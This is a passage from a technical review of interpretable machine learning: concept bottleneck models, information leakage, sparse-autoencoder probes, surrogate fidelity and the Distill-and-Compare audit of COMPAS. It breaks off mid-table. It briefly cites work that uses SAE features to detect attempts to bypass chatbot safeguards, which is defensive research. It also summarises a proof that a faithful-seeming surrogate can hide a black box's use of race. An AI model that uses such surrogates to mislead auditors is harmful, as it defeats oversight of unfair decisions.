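The linear model with distillation comes within a point of the probe, but that gap isn't a fair estimate of the accuracy lost by using concepts, because a linear model scores well even with meaningless ones. The model with a ReLU gives a better estimate, though still imperfect. With random strings as concepts, it lost about 25 points but was still roughly 60% accurate, on a task where guessing gives 1%. The head can learn from nonsense words because a vision-language model's score for them varies from image to image. Tapli and colleagues say that their distilled models need further tests for leakage.

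The gap also depends on the vision-language model. With the ResNet-50 backbone, the gap to the probe was 5.7 points when SAIL supplied the concept scores and 1.2 points when SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, did. But the test with random strings used SAIL, so it doesn't show whether SigLIP's smaller gap comes from better concepts or more leakage. The team also didn't report the NEC of these models.

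### SAE features against ordinary probes

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether classifiers built on SAE features do especially well when training data are scarce or noisy, as one might expect because an SAE separates activations into cleaner features. Their paper, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, is the 113-task evaluation that Peng and colleagues cite. The yes/no tasks included deciding whether a sentence is grammatical and whether a headline made the front page.

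They took the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a language model, at the last token of each text. For the SAE probe, they chose the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. They compared it with dense probes, which use the raw activations. These included logistic regression, boosted trees, a small neural network and two other methods, each tuned over ten settings.

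For each task, the team chose the method with the best AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on test data. They did this once with only dense probes available and once with SAE probes added. Comparing the two results shows whether SAE probes would help someone who already has good alternatives. With up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, but average test AUROC was slightly lower than with dense probes alone.

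The harder conditions didn't favour SAEs either:

- **Little data:** with between 2 and 1,024 training examples, adding SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement.
- **Unbalanced classes:** the same was true when one class made up anywhere from 5% to 95% of the examples.
- **Wrong labels:** with up to half the training labels corrupted, SAE probes did no better on average than logistic regression on the raw activations.
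- **Changed inputs:** on eight tasks with altered test texts, SAE probes often did worse. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it responded to the English words.

In one test, a single SAE feature was more accurate than logistic regression on the raw activations at classifying sentences that the dataset had wrongly labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. But the logistic regression could also be used to find these labelling errors.

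Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported a more favourable result in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They used SAE features from Gemma 2 models to detect toxic language, harmful prompts and attempts to bypass a chatbot's safeguards. They summed each feature's values over all tokens, recorded whether each total exceeded 1, and fitted a logistic regression to these yes/no values. Its macro F1 score, which combines precision and recall and counts both classes equally, was above 0.8, higher than the scores of a word-count model and a probe on the last token's activations.

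The choice of baseline may explain part of the disagreement. Gallifant and colleagues' SAE classifier used every token, while their dense probe used only the last. On 60 of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks, SAE probes that used every token beat last-token dense probes 19.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% for SAE probes that used only the last token. When the team added a dense probe that learns which tokens to attend to, the win rate of the every-token SAE probes fell to 8.7%.

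Lamsiyah and colleagues agree that the choice of baseline matters but caution against attributing the whole disagreement to it. The two studies also differ in their data, feature selection and classifiers, and only an experiment that varies one of these at a time could separate their effects. For a known target, Lamsiyah and colleagues advise starting with a well-tuned dense probe given the same number of labels.

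Two later results support the more sceptical view. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations whose true features are known. Dense probes reached an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE, and mislabelled data cannot explain the gap because the true features are known. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports that a newer design clearly beat older SAEs on one standard benchmark but did only slightly better on the 113 tasks.

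A readable model built on SAE features may be acceptable even if it is slightly less accurate than one built on raw activations, as long as people can check the features. Gallifant and colleagues' classifier scored well, but it could use a whole dictionary of at least 16,000 features, so a short, readable sum of features might not do as well. Kantamneni and colleagues' probes with 16 features are closer to such a sum, and accuracy rose when the probes used more features.

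### An invertible map

*Concept Bottleneck Model with Zero Performance Loss* (Wang, Popel and Sulam, 2025) presents CBM-zero, a method that converts a black box into a CBM without changing any of its predictions. The method uses an invertible map from the embedding to the concept values, so those values determine the embedding exactly.

The simplest invertible map is a square matrix A. If c = Az, then z = A⁻¹c, and a black box whose last step computes w·z can compute the same score from the concepts:

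w·z = (wA⁻¹)·c.

This equality holds for every invertible A, even a random one, so the unchanged accuracy is not evidence that the concepts are meaningful. Because A is invertible, the concept values together keep all the information in the embedding. If the embedding of an X-ray reveals which hospital took it, the concept values do too, even if no concept is about hospitals.

CBM-zero's weighted sum reproduces the black box's predictions exactly, which removes one source of doubt. Wang and colleagues report that its explanations are comparable to those of other CBMs. Its usefulness as a CBM depends on how well the concept values match their names and how many concepts a prediction needs.

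### What side channels cost

Side channels, such as the residual model in a post-hoc CBM or the unnamed units in CB-LLM, recover accuracy but make the model harder to interpret. Guide Labs reports a small scaling offset for Steerling, which also has unnamed features. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) measure how much such models depend on their side channels.

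The Sidechannel Independence Score comes from running each model twice, first normally and then with the side channel's output replaced by something that doesn't depend on the input, such as its average behaviour over the training data. The score is the share of inputs for which both runs give the same prediction. If 620 of 1,000 predictions stay the same, the score is 62%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points by the paper's formula.

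The score is easy to understand but can be misleadingly high when one outcome is rare. Suppose a model normally predicts "no" for 90% of patients, and always predicts "no" when the side channel is off. Its score is 90%, even though its concepts alone identify none of the other 10%. Builders should therefore also report accuracy for each outcome separately with the side channel off.

Debot and Marra also used the difference between the two runs as a training penalty. A larger penalty makes the model rely more on its concepts but usually makes it somewhat less accurate. They tested the penalty on photographs of faces and on the task of adding two handwritten digits.

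Without the penalty, the models relied heavily on their side channels, even on the digit task, where the concepts are the digits and determine the answer. With the penalty, models with a neural-network head solved the digit task using almost only the concepts. Models with a linear head could be accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both. A linear head can't represent some combinations of concepts, such as "exactly one of these two is present", so the side channel has to supply them. A more flexible head fixes this but is harder to interpret.

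An independence penalty sometimes lowers accuracy very little. When predicting whether a face looks young, a linear model was 84.9% accurate without the penalty and 84.8% with it. The penalty shifted many of the largest weights from unnamed units to concepts such as grey hair.

Measures of leakage can't replace this test. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four CBM designs, and the one with almost no measured leakage predicts the outcome from the image instead of from its concepts.

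### Where the cost is small and where it is large

The table compares readable models with black boxes on the same data. Costs in different units are not directly comparable.

| Data | Readable model | Black box's result | Readable model's result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee X-rays | CBM with expert concepts (Koh and colleagues) | Error 0.441 | Error 0.418 | None |
| Credit records | Distilled additive model (Tan and colleagues) | AUROC 0.794 | AUROC 0.794 | None |
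| AI-written text, familiar sources | Sparse head on SAE features (Dugan and colleagues) | AUROC 0.998 | AUROC 0.992 | 0.006 |
| Bird photographs | Mechanistic CBM, about 5 concepts (De Santis and colleagues) | 76.7% | 73.7% | 3.0 points |
| Skin lesions | The same | 79.4% | 72.8% | 6.6 points |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | Emb-GAM (Singh and colleagues) | 87.5% | 81.6% | 5.9 points |
| Hospital notes, predicting death | LLM-labelled features (McInerney and colleagues) | AUROC 0.874 | AUROC 0.806 | 0.068 |
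| Scenes (Places365) | CBM with ReLU and distillation (Tapli and colleagues) | 47.3% | 35.4% | 11.9 points |
| Bike rentals | Distilled additive model (Tan and colleagues) | Error 0.38 | Error 0.98 | 2.6 times the error |

Almost no accuracy is lost when the features contain what determines the outcome and a simple head can combine them. This is true of both the arthritis concepts and the nearly additive credit data.

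Large losses of accuracy have several causes. Twelve questions about a patient leave out much of what a hospital record contains. In the Emb-GAM and bike rental examples, the features were readable from the start, but the head was too simple to capture context or interactions.

A strict limit on the number of concepts also increases the loss in accuracy. On skin lesions, the mechanistic CBM lost 6.6 points with about five concepts, but an average of 3.9 points across the limits from 5 to 30 that De Santis and colleagues used. Interpretable predictors don't always lose accuracy on scenes. Rao and colleagues' CLIP-based model lost none on Places365, but its predictions could draw on far more concepts than a person would want to check.

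## Testing whether the features mean what their names say

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) can predict well even if its concepts are meaningless, as Tapli and colleagues showed in experiments with random strings. A concept's name can mislead in two separate ways. One is leakage, where the concept's value carries information about the outcome beyond what the name means. The concept can also be unfaithful, which means its value doesn't track the named property on the data where people use the model.

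### Leakage with a single concept

Suppose an extractor outputs 0.9 for "striped" on every zebra photograph and 0.8 on every tiger photograph. Both animals are striped, so with a cut-off of 0.5 the extractor labels every photograph correctly. A head that computes 40 × (value − 0.85) gives zebras a score of 2 and tigers a score of −2, which convert to 88% and 12% probabilities of "zebra". The head therefore separates the animals perfectly using a feature named after a property they share.

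An accurate correction can then cause a wrong prediction. For example, if a user sees that a tiger is striped and enters 1, the score rises to 6 and the probability of "zebra" rises to 99.8%.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines this fault with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Task leakage occurs when

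I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where Ĉ is the extractor's value, C is the true value and Y is the outcome. If zebras and tigers are equally common, the true value of "striped" gives no information about which animal is in the photograph, while the extractor's value gives one full bit. A value can also reveal more about another concept, such as "has hooves", than real stripes would. This is inter-concept leakage.

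Leakage and inaccuracy can each occur without the other. For example, an extractor that outputs 0.9 or 0.1 for "striped" at random leaks no information about the animal, but its values can't be used to tell whether the photograph shows stripes.

### Attempts to remove leakage

In the 2021 paper *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps to show that an extractor can predict a concept accurately while relying on unrelated parts of the image. They found less extra information when the head was trained independently, on true concept values. Also in 2021, Mahinpei and colleagues showed that soft concept values let a head recover information about other concepts or the outcome.

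In 2022, Havasi and colleagues proposed rounding each value to yes or no before it reaches the head, which would give zebras and tigers the same value for "striped". Their autoregressive version predicts concepts one after another, so each prediction can use the earlier ones. Rounded values still leak if the extractor's mistakes depend on the outcome, as they did for the smokers who returned to hospital.

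Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the usual training objective. It rewards a unit for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise it for encoding anything else. Their minimal CBM adds a penalty for this, so training maximises

log q(y | z) + β Σ log q(c_j | z_j) − γ Σ D_KL(p(z_j | x) ‖ q(z_j | c_j)).

Here z_j is the value of the unit for concept j, and z is the list of all these values. The first term rewards predicting the outcome y, and the second rewards predicting each concept c_j. D_KL measures how much the distribution of z_j given the whole input x differs from its distribution given only the true concept. For the bell curves the team uses, it equals half the squared distance between the unit's average output and a fixed target, which is +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent.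 Average outputs of 3.5 for zebras and 2.5 for tigers would each incur a penalty of 0.125γ. Both penalties are zero only when both averages equal 3.

To test this, the team left some known properties off the concept list and measured how much the units' values reduced the remaining uncertainty about those properties. One task was to identify an object's shape in pictures of a robot arm, with the object's horizontal position left off the list. In the table, "leaked" refers to that position.

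| Model | Leaked | Shape accuracy | Bird species accuracy | Bird concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 35.0% | 100.0% | 77.4% | |
| Ordinary CBM | 28.1% | 99.9% | 77.6% | 96.3% |
| Autoregressive CBM | 28.2% | 24.2% | 75.5% | 96.2% |
| Minimal CBM, weak penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% | 78.3% | 96.3% |
| Minimal CBM, medium penalty | 6.7% | 46.0% | 77.4% | 96.1% |
| Minimal CBM, strong penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 73.5% | 95.8% |

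The ordinary CBM recognised shapes almost perfectly from concepts that support only about 25% accuracy on their own. Most of its accuracy therefore came from leaked information, and its concept accuracy would not have revealed this. The bird concepts carry much more information about the species, so removing leakage lowered accuracy on birds by only a few points.

The autoregressive model's units contained as much hidden information as the ordinary CBM's, but its low shape accuracy suggests that rounding kept this information from reaching the head. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, even the strong version of the penalty reduced the leaked share only from 18.5% to 17.6%.

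Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, use a different penalty. Their training maximises

I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) − βI(X; C),

where X is the input, Z the network's internal code, C the concept layer and Y the outcome. On the bird photographs, the penalty raised the accuracy of a jointly trained soft CBM from 70.8% to 72.7%. It also cut a measure of how much concepts wrongly reveal about one another from 4.69 to 2.01. For an independently trained CBM with yes/no concepts, the same measure barely changed, from 3.77 to 3.58.

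These are useful gains, but it is unclear whether they come from the intended mechanism. Galliamov and colleagues expected the penalty to make concepts retain less information about the input, yet ordinary CBMs in some cases retained less than the penalised ones. The objective also doesn't penalise leakage specifically. In the zebra example, separating the animals adds one bit to I(C; Y) and incurs a penalty of β bits, so with the team's setting of β = 0.5 the separation still improves the objective, and only the concept labels discourage it. The minimal CBM penalises what a value reveals beyond the true concept, which is closer to the definition of leakage.

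### Perfect predictions from unfaithful concepts

Post-hoc CBMs are especially likely to have unfaithful concepts, because people often train the concept layer on images from a different dataset or on labels from another model. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Laines Schmalwasser and colleagues, examines both practices.

The team first replaced the concepts with random directions in the network's activations and trained only the head. As they added more directions, accuracy on CIFAR-100 approached that of the original network. Concept bottleneck models (CBMs) that used real concepts, from sources such as ConceptNet and GPT-3, did only slightly better than models that used the same number of random directions.

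Srivastava and colleagues' proof assumes at least as many random concepts as the embedding has dimensions. Far fewer can be enough, because activations usually vary in far fewer independent ways than that. Suppose an activation vector a has d numbers but depends on only m underlying numbers z, so that a = Uz for some matrix U. Random concepts c = Pa then equal PUz. With at least m of them, one can almost always solve for z:

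z = (PU)†c,

where † marks the pseudoinverse, the matrix that solves such a system. A linear head can therefore rebuild the activations and apply the black box's own final layer to them.

For example, the activations (z₁, z₂, z₁ + z₂) contain three numbers, only two of which are independent. Adding the first to the third gives a meaningless concept c₁ = 2z₁ + z₂, and adding the second to the third gives c₂ = z₁ + 2z₂. A head can compute z₁ as (2c₁ − c₂)/3.

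Real activations are more likely to lie near a curved surface than a flat one. A version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about random projections, covers this case. By this version, the number of random concepts needed to roughly preserve the distances between activations grows in proportion to m but only logarithmically with d.

Schmalwasser and colleagues measured faithfulness directly using artificial images of objects with a known shape, colour and texture. The task was to identify which of 36 combinations an image showed, so guessing would be right about 3% of the time. They compared the usual learned head with one that applied the true rule. For example, under this rule an object is a red striped square if and only if it is red, striped and square.

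| How the concept layer learned | Concept accuracy on the task's images | Learned head | True-rule head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task's images, correct labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Images of several objects, all with the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Images of several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task's images, 25% of labels flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
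| Task's images, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task's images, labels from DINOv3, another vision model | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Task's images, labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned head was almost perfect in every case, so its accuracy didn't show whether the features matched their names. The concept layer trained on abstract patterns recognised concepts in those patterns 98% of the time, which would also have falsely reassured a builder who didn't test it on the task's images. With Grounding DINO's labels, the true-rule head did little better than guessing.

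Average concept accuracy can also make an extractor look better or worse than it is. Grounding DINO often missed concepts that were present. If every image has three of twelve possible concepts, an extractor that always outputs "no" is 75% accurate but can't identify a single object. On images of several objects that all had the concept, however, concept accuracy was only 70%, but the true-rule head got 99%. The concept directions were nearly right in that case, so the low concept accuracy probably reflects a misplaced cut-off between "yes" and "no".

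In the same experiment, a standard measure of leakage showed that the learned head used extra information even when the concept layer had learned faithful concepts from the task's own images.

### Why random label errors do less harm than systematic ones

The table shows a large difference between random and systematic labelling errors, and the gradient of the training loss explains most of it. For one image, let f be the network's activations, c* the true label, c̃ the label used in training and ĉ the concept layer's output. In a logistic regression, the gradient of the loss for that image is the error in the output multiplied by the activations. Training on the imperfect labels stops when the average gradient is zero:

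E[(ĉ − c̃)f] = 0.

At the same weights, the gradient for the true labels is

E[(ĉ − c*)f] = E[(ĉ − c̃)f] + E[(c̃ − c*)f] = E[(c̃ − c*)f].

If this is also zero, training on the imperfect labels has produced the best weights for the true labels. This happens when the labels are correct or when the product of the label error and each activation averages to zero.

Suppose a labeller marks "boat" in every picture of water, and 10% of the pictures show water without a boat. The labels are too high by 1 in those pictures, so an activation that is 1 for water and 0 otherwise has a gradient of 0.1. Training on true labels would reduce the weight on water, but the labeller's mistakes keep it high, so the "boat" concept remains partly a water detector even after training on more pictures with the same mistake.

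Random label flips don't strictly average out, although Schmalwasser and colleagues treat them as if they do. Flipping a share p of the labels lowers a true 1 by p on average and raises a true 0 by p, so the errors depend on whether the concept is present. With 25% flips, the average label is 0.75 where the concept is present and 0.25 where it is absent. The concept layer's outputs move towards 0.5, but 0.5 still separates "yes" from "no", which fits the 98% accuracy in the table. The outputs would be inaccurate if a head or user treated them as probabilities.

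The team also suggests ranking labellers by the average correlation between their errors and the network's activations. Grounding DINO ranked best because it had the lowest correlation, at 0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. But it also produced by far the worst true-rule head, so this ranking is a poor basis for choosing a labeller.

### A sequence of tests

A builder can start by replacing the concept directions with the same number of random ones, retraining the head with the same limit on concepts per prediction, and comparing accuracy. This test needs no concept labels. If the random version does about as well, the original model's accuracy is not evidence that its concepts are meaningful.

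When the concept examples come from a different dataset, the builder should check how different it is. A simple classifier tries to tell the concept images from the task's images using the network's activations. If its error rate is ε, the estimated distance between the datasets is

d = 2(1 − 2ε).

The value of d is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it is always right. A theorem shows that the concept error on the task is at most the error on the concept data plus d/2 and some smaller terms. If the classifier's error rate ε is 0.05, d/2 is already 0.9, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing, but a high d is still a useful warning. On the artificial images, Schmalwasser and colleagues found a correlation above 0.9 between d and the concept layer's loss of accuracy on new data. The correlation was above 0.85 for bird photographs and Broden, a general collection of labelled images,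 but it is based on only four pairings of the two datasets.

The next test requires people to label a sample of the task's images. It matters most when another model supplied the training labels. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) tested three CBMs that learn from vision-language models, including LaBo and VLG-CBM, and gave each the experts' concept list. The models' labels could still differ noticeably from the experts', and many correct predictions relied on poor concepts.

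A small number of hand labels can also improve the model. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model's embeddings to spread experts' labels to similar images. With experts labelling as little as 1% of the data, the concepts were more accurate than those from the vision-language model alone. The builder should keep the images used for this separate from those used for testing.

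The hand-labelled sample also lets the builder test a true-rule head, which predicts the label using the rule that holds for the true concept values. In some fields, an accepted rule such as a clinical scoring system can serve as this head. Otherwise, the builder can fit one to the true concept values in the sample. The builder then gives the true-rule head the extractor's values for new images. If it does much worse than the usual head, which is learned from the extractor's values, the usual head is either compensating for unfaithful concepts or using leaked information.

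Debole and colleagues' 2025 study includes a test specifically for leakage. The test adds concepts one at a time in order of how strongly their true values correlate with the outcome, weakest first. At each step, one classifier predicts the outcome from the concepts' true values and another predicts it from the extractor's values. The test then averages the second classifier's lead over the first. For zebras and tigers, the true value of "striped" allows only guessing while the extractor's value allows perfect prediction, so the leak would be obvious.

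Finally, the builder can edit an input and check whether the concept's value responds as its name implies. Removing the stripes from a photograph should lower the value of "striped", while changing the background should not. Dugan and colleagues similarly rewrote documents to remove one described feature at a time.

A builder can also test an SAE feature by steering, which means strengthening or weakening the feature inside the network and watching the output. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) describes a feature of a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, whose label described when it was active but not what it did. The feature's strongest examples suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer". The model normally gave such a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Strengthening the feature should have raised that share,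 but at the highest setting it fell to zero. At half that strength, the model adopted the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of the answers were fully coherent.

Testing one feature at a time can also miss its role. Weakening any one of three related features left recipes and repair instructions intact, but weakening all three turned 7 of 72 answers into sentences full of placeholders. Disturbing the activations by the same amount in random directions did this in only 6 of 2,400 answers. A builder who tries steering therefore needs a random-direction control, and should also check the quality of the text. The usual detectors for loops and abnormal length flagged no broken text in some settings where the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal.

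Steering matters most when people use a feature's name to explain what the original network does. If a separate head only reads the feature's value, changing the input is the more relevant check.

### The case for allowing some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to remove all leakage makes CBMs impractical. Real concept lists are almost always incomplete, so a model that uses only the named concepts leaves out information it needs. He proposes allowing "benign" leakage, in which each concept's representation has one part that corrections change and another that they don't. The part that corrections change should give the head as much information about the outcome as the true concept would. The unchanged parts should together hold any other information in the input about the outcome.

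For zebras and tigers, such a model could set "striped" to 1 for both and store an unnamed number that is positive for zebras and negative for tigers. Confirming that the animal has stripes would not change the prediction.

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a second task loss, calculated with every concept set to its true value. He tested it on the bird photographs, using two models and only 22 of the 112 concepts. One model had 500 unnamed units alongside the concepts, and the other was an independently trained CBM with very little leakage.

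| | With 500 unnamed units | Little leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Bird species accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept AUROC | 0.937 | 0.939 |

Simulated user corrections also improved the model with unnamed units. For each species, its five largest weights were on an average of 4.3 of the same inputs as the low-leakage model's, almost as many as two training runs of the low-leakage model shared (4.5). Without the added loss, the overlap was only 2.0. He concludes that the leaky model is no less interpretable by the usual measures, and says he struggles to see a reason to choose the low-leakage one.

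This is a good answer to the claim that leakage always ruins corrections. But critics can reply that almost 26 points of the model's accuracy depend on information nobody has named. If the zebra photographs all came from the savannah and the tiger photographs from zoos, the unnamed number might encode the background. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern but doesn't try to rebut that concern, because they affect neural networks in general. People often choose a CBM to find such shortcuts, so it is little comfort that other networks have them too. He also notes that leakage can make corrections much less effective when the data change.

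His interpretability measures are also inconclusive. Comparing the five largest weights gives little information about the combined effect of the other 517 inputs. Switching off the unnamed units, as in Debot and Marra's test, would measure their influence directly. A good response to corrections does not show that a concept is faithful either. In another of his experiments, a network trained with the added loss but no concept loss responded well to corrections, although its units matched their assigned concepts with an average AUROC of only 0.81.

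The two sides disagree less about design than about principle. Almudévar and colleagues suggest adding a separate unit for useful information outside the concept list, so that the named units can stay free of it. Users would then know which part of a prediction the named concepts don't explain. They can't know this when the extra information is hidden in the value of a unit named "striped".

It may also be possible to find the missing concept and add it to the list. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) look for hidden concepts that make the named ones seem to contradict each other. For example, someone who believes the Earth is flat expects anyone moving closer to the North Pole to move away from the South Pole. But a diver who descends gets closer to both, which that person can't explain without the concept of depth.

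The method compares pairs of named concepts with each feature of an SAE. It flags a conflict when, for example, two concepts point in opposite directions but both align with the same SAE feature. The comparison gives more weight to directions that strongly affect a black box's predictions near its decision boundary. In 50 simulations of the Earth example, this weighted comparison distinguished a round Earth from a flat one, while an ordinary geometric one did not. A person still has to work out what the conflicting feature represents, and the new concept then needs the same tests as the others.

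## Testing whether the simple model follows the black box

Even if every concept is accurately named, a head can combine the concepts differently than the black box does. This is a serious fault if the head is a surrogate for the black box, but harmless if it replaces the black box and predicts outcomes well.

### Measuring agreement

For yes/no decisions, the usual measure of fidelity is label agreement, the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the black box give the same answer. For scores, one can report the typical difference between the two (RMSE) or the share of variance explained,

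R² = 1 − Σ(F(x) − S(x))² / Σ(F(x) − F̄)²,

where F(x) is the black box's score, S(x) is the surrogate's and F̄ is the black box's average score. R² is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a surrogate that always outputs the average.

These measures are all averages, so they can hide failures in the cases that matter most. Suppose a lender's black box refuses 1,000 of 10,000 applicants, and a surrogate approves 500 of those 1,000 but agrees on everyone else. Label agreement is 95%, yet the surrogate misses half of the refusals, which are the decisions people are most likely to contest. A surrogate that approved everyone would reach 90%. With refusals coded as 1 and approvals as 0, the first surrogate's R² is 1 − 0.05/0.09, or 44%, which shows the failure more clearly. Reporting agreement separately for refusals (50%) and approvals (100%) shows it more clearly still.

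Agreement can also vary between groups of people. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) fitted additive models and sparse trees to the predictions of black boxes on four datasets. They measured how far agreement fell below the average for the group where it was lowest. For a neural network that predicted which law students would pass the bar exam, agreement for the lowest of five racial groups was 13.5 points below average with the additive model and 11.5 points below with the tree. On the other three datasets, the gap was at most 1.5 points. Giving the tree equal numbers of training examples from each group did not reliably help. The group with the lowest agreement was not always a minority, so an auditor has to measure agreement for every group.

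### Same outputs, different reasons

Even perfect agreement doesn't show that the surrogate and the black box use the same features. In the earlier product example, surrogates with different weights fitted equally well when the two inputs always matched. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) uses the same fact to prove that a perfect surrogate can mislead. If a black box relies on a prohibited feature that always equals a permitted one, a surrogate can use only the permitted feature and still match every output.

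Real features seldom match exactly, so Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove a version that allows for errors. A surrogate without the prohibited features can still satisfy the user if

L + 2ε_R + ε_A ≤ ε₊.

L is how often the best unrestricted surrogate disagrees with the black box. ε_R is the disagreement between the black box and the best complex model that doesn't use the prohibited features. ε_A is the fidelity lost when a surrogate of that complex model also can't use them, and ε₊ is the most disagreement the user will accept. If the first three are 2%, 2% and 1%, the left side is 7%. A user who accepts 90% fidelity (ε₊ = 10%) could then receive a surrogate that leaves out race, although the black box uses it.

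As with sparse heads, many surrogates that use different features can fit almost equally well, an instance of what Vidal and Ferry call the Rashomon effect. It helps to fit several surrogates, because a feature that matters in every high-fidelity one is better supported than a feature that matters in only some.

A test also measures agreement only on the inputs it includes. Suppose the lender's black box approves every applicant whose income field is blank. If all the test records include an income, a surrogate can match the black box on every one and still miss this rule.

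### Predicting an error and causing it

A surrogate fitted to recorded outputs gives predictive evidence, meaning that its features help predict what the black box will do. Causal evidence requires changing a feature and seeing whether the black box's output changes. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, collected both kinds of evidence about SAE features in two small Gemma 3 language models answering multiple-choice questions.

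Across eight datasets, linear classifiers on the SAE features distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of about 0.72. Many of the features were tied to the format, such as the letter of the correct option or the wording of the prompt. The team screened out the features most at risk of tracking format and picked 55 for causal tests. They set each feature to zero or to its average, or strengthened it, and checked whether the answer changed.

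When they did this on the words of the question or the options, the features shifted the model's preference between the right answer and the strongest wrong one more than random active features did. But when the model had answered wrongly, only 0.189% of the changes produced the right answer, compared with 0.058% for random features. Of about 41,000 changes, 35 corrected a wrong answer and 36 made a right answer wrong.

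Nourbakhsh and colleagues also adapted HalluSAE, an existing method that chooses features to detect false answers. Its features predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.775, but random sets of active features reached 0.761. HalluSAE's features shifted preferences far more than the team's own features but didn't correct significantly more answers, and 95.5% of HalluSAE's features failed the check for format effects. The team changed one feature at a time, so a group of features might still control errors together. But a feature's weight in an error detector was poor evidence that the feature caused the errors, and the same caution applies to weights in a surrogate.

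### Distill-and-Compare

Outside auditors often cannot query a black box. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) describes an audit that needs only a table of past cases with the black box's risk scores, the true outcomes and some of the features.

The auditor fits two additive models to the same cases and features. The mimic model predicts the black box's risk scores, and the outcome model predicts what happened, such as whether a borrower defaulted. For each feature, the auditor subtracts the outcome model's curve from the mimic model's. Where the difference is positive, the black box appears to assign more risk than the outcomes support. Additive models suit this comparison because the auditor can subtract their curves, whereas there is no obvious way to subtract one decision tree from another.

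The two models also need comparable scales. The Chicago police scored people's risk of being involved in a shooting, but the actual risk was nearly flat for scores below 350 and then rose sharply. The team therefore transforms such scores so that they rise linearly with the log-odds of the outcome. Refitting both models on many splits of the data gives a 95% interval for each difference between them.

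Tan and colleagues first tried the method on two scores whose design was partly or fully known. The first was a published formula for estimating whether a person stopped by New York police had a weapon. It gave 3, 1 and 1 points for three circumstances. The mimic model recovered these numbers and gave every other feature zero. For the second score, the Chicago police had said which 8 of 16 features it used. The mimic model's curves were flat for the 8 unused features, which included race and sex, even though some of them were useful in the outcome model.

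The team gives both models race and sex, even when the black box may not receive them. Without these columns, any racial difference would be attributed to correlated features such as income and wouldn't be visible in the curves. Because of these correlations, a sloping race curve doesn't prove that the black box has race as an input.

They then audited COMPAS, the reoffending score, using ProPublica's data. The mimic and outcome models agreed closely on the effect of prior offences but differed elsewhere:

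- **Age:** COMPAS appeared to give 18- and 19-year-olds less risk than the outcomes supported.
- **Race:** it appeared to give African American defendants too much risk and white defendants too little.
- **Sex:** it appeared to give women too much risk and men too little.

Only 3% of the people in the data were between 18 and 20, so the age result is less certain. Tan and colleagues also warn that past discrimination may have biased the outcomes themselves.

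A larger problem is that the mimic model's typical error was 2 points on a scale from 1 to 10. A random forest did no better, which suggests that the table lacked something COMPAS uses. The paper includes a test for such missing information. Suppose a lender's score uses past bankruptcies, but the auditor's table omits them. For applicants who have been bankrupt, the mimic model will tend to mispredict the score and the outcome model the default risk, so the two models' errors will be positively correlated.

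For COMPAS, the 95% interval for this correlation was 0.10 to 0.13, while for the other scores it was close to zero. Adding 3,000 people to the mimic model's training data reduced its error only from 2.0 to 1.98, so missing features seem a more likely cause than a shortage of data. If a missing feature is correlated with race, it could produce some of the difference in the race curves. The audit is therefore open to the same objection Rudin made to ProPublica's analysis, that an imperfect surrogate cannot show how COMPAS uses race.

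The test can also miss features. If a lender lowers applicants' scores for something unrelated to default, the outcome model is no less accurate without it, and the errors may not be correlated.

The team's audit of Lending Club, an online lender, found no sign of missing features. In loans from 2007 and 2008, around the time of the US housing crisis, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more than it did in later years. This pattern was much weaker in the lender's scores than in the actual defaults, perhaps because the company updated its model slowly.

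### Surrogates that look fairer than the black box

Suppose the lender's 10,000 applicants are half men and half women, and the black box refuses 200 men and 800 women. The three surrogates in the table each agree with the black box on at least 94% of applicants.

| | Men refused | Women refused | Gap in refusal rates | Agreement, men | Agreement, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 200 | 800 | 12 points | | |
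| Surrogate that misses half the refusals in each group | 100 | 400 | 6 points | 98% | 92% |
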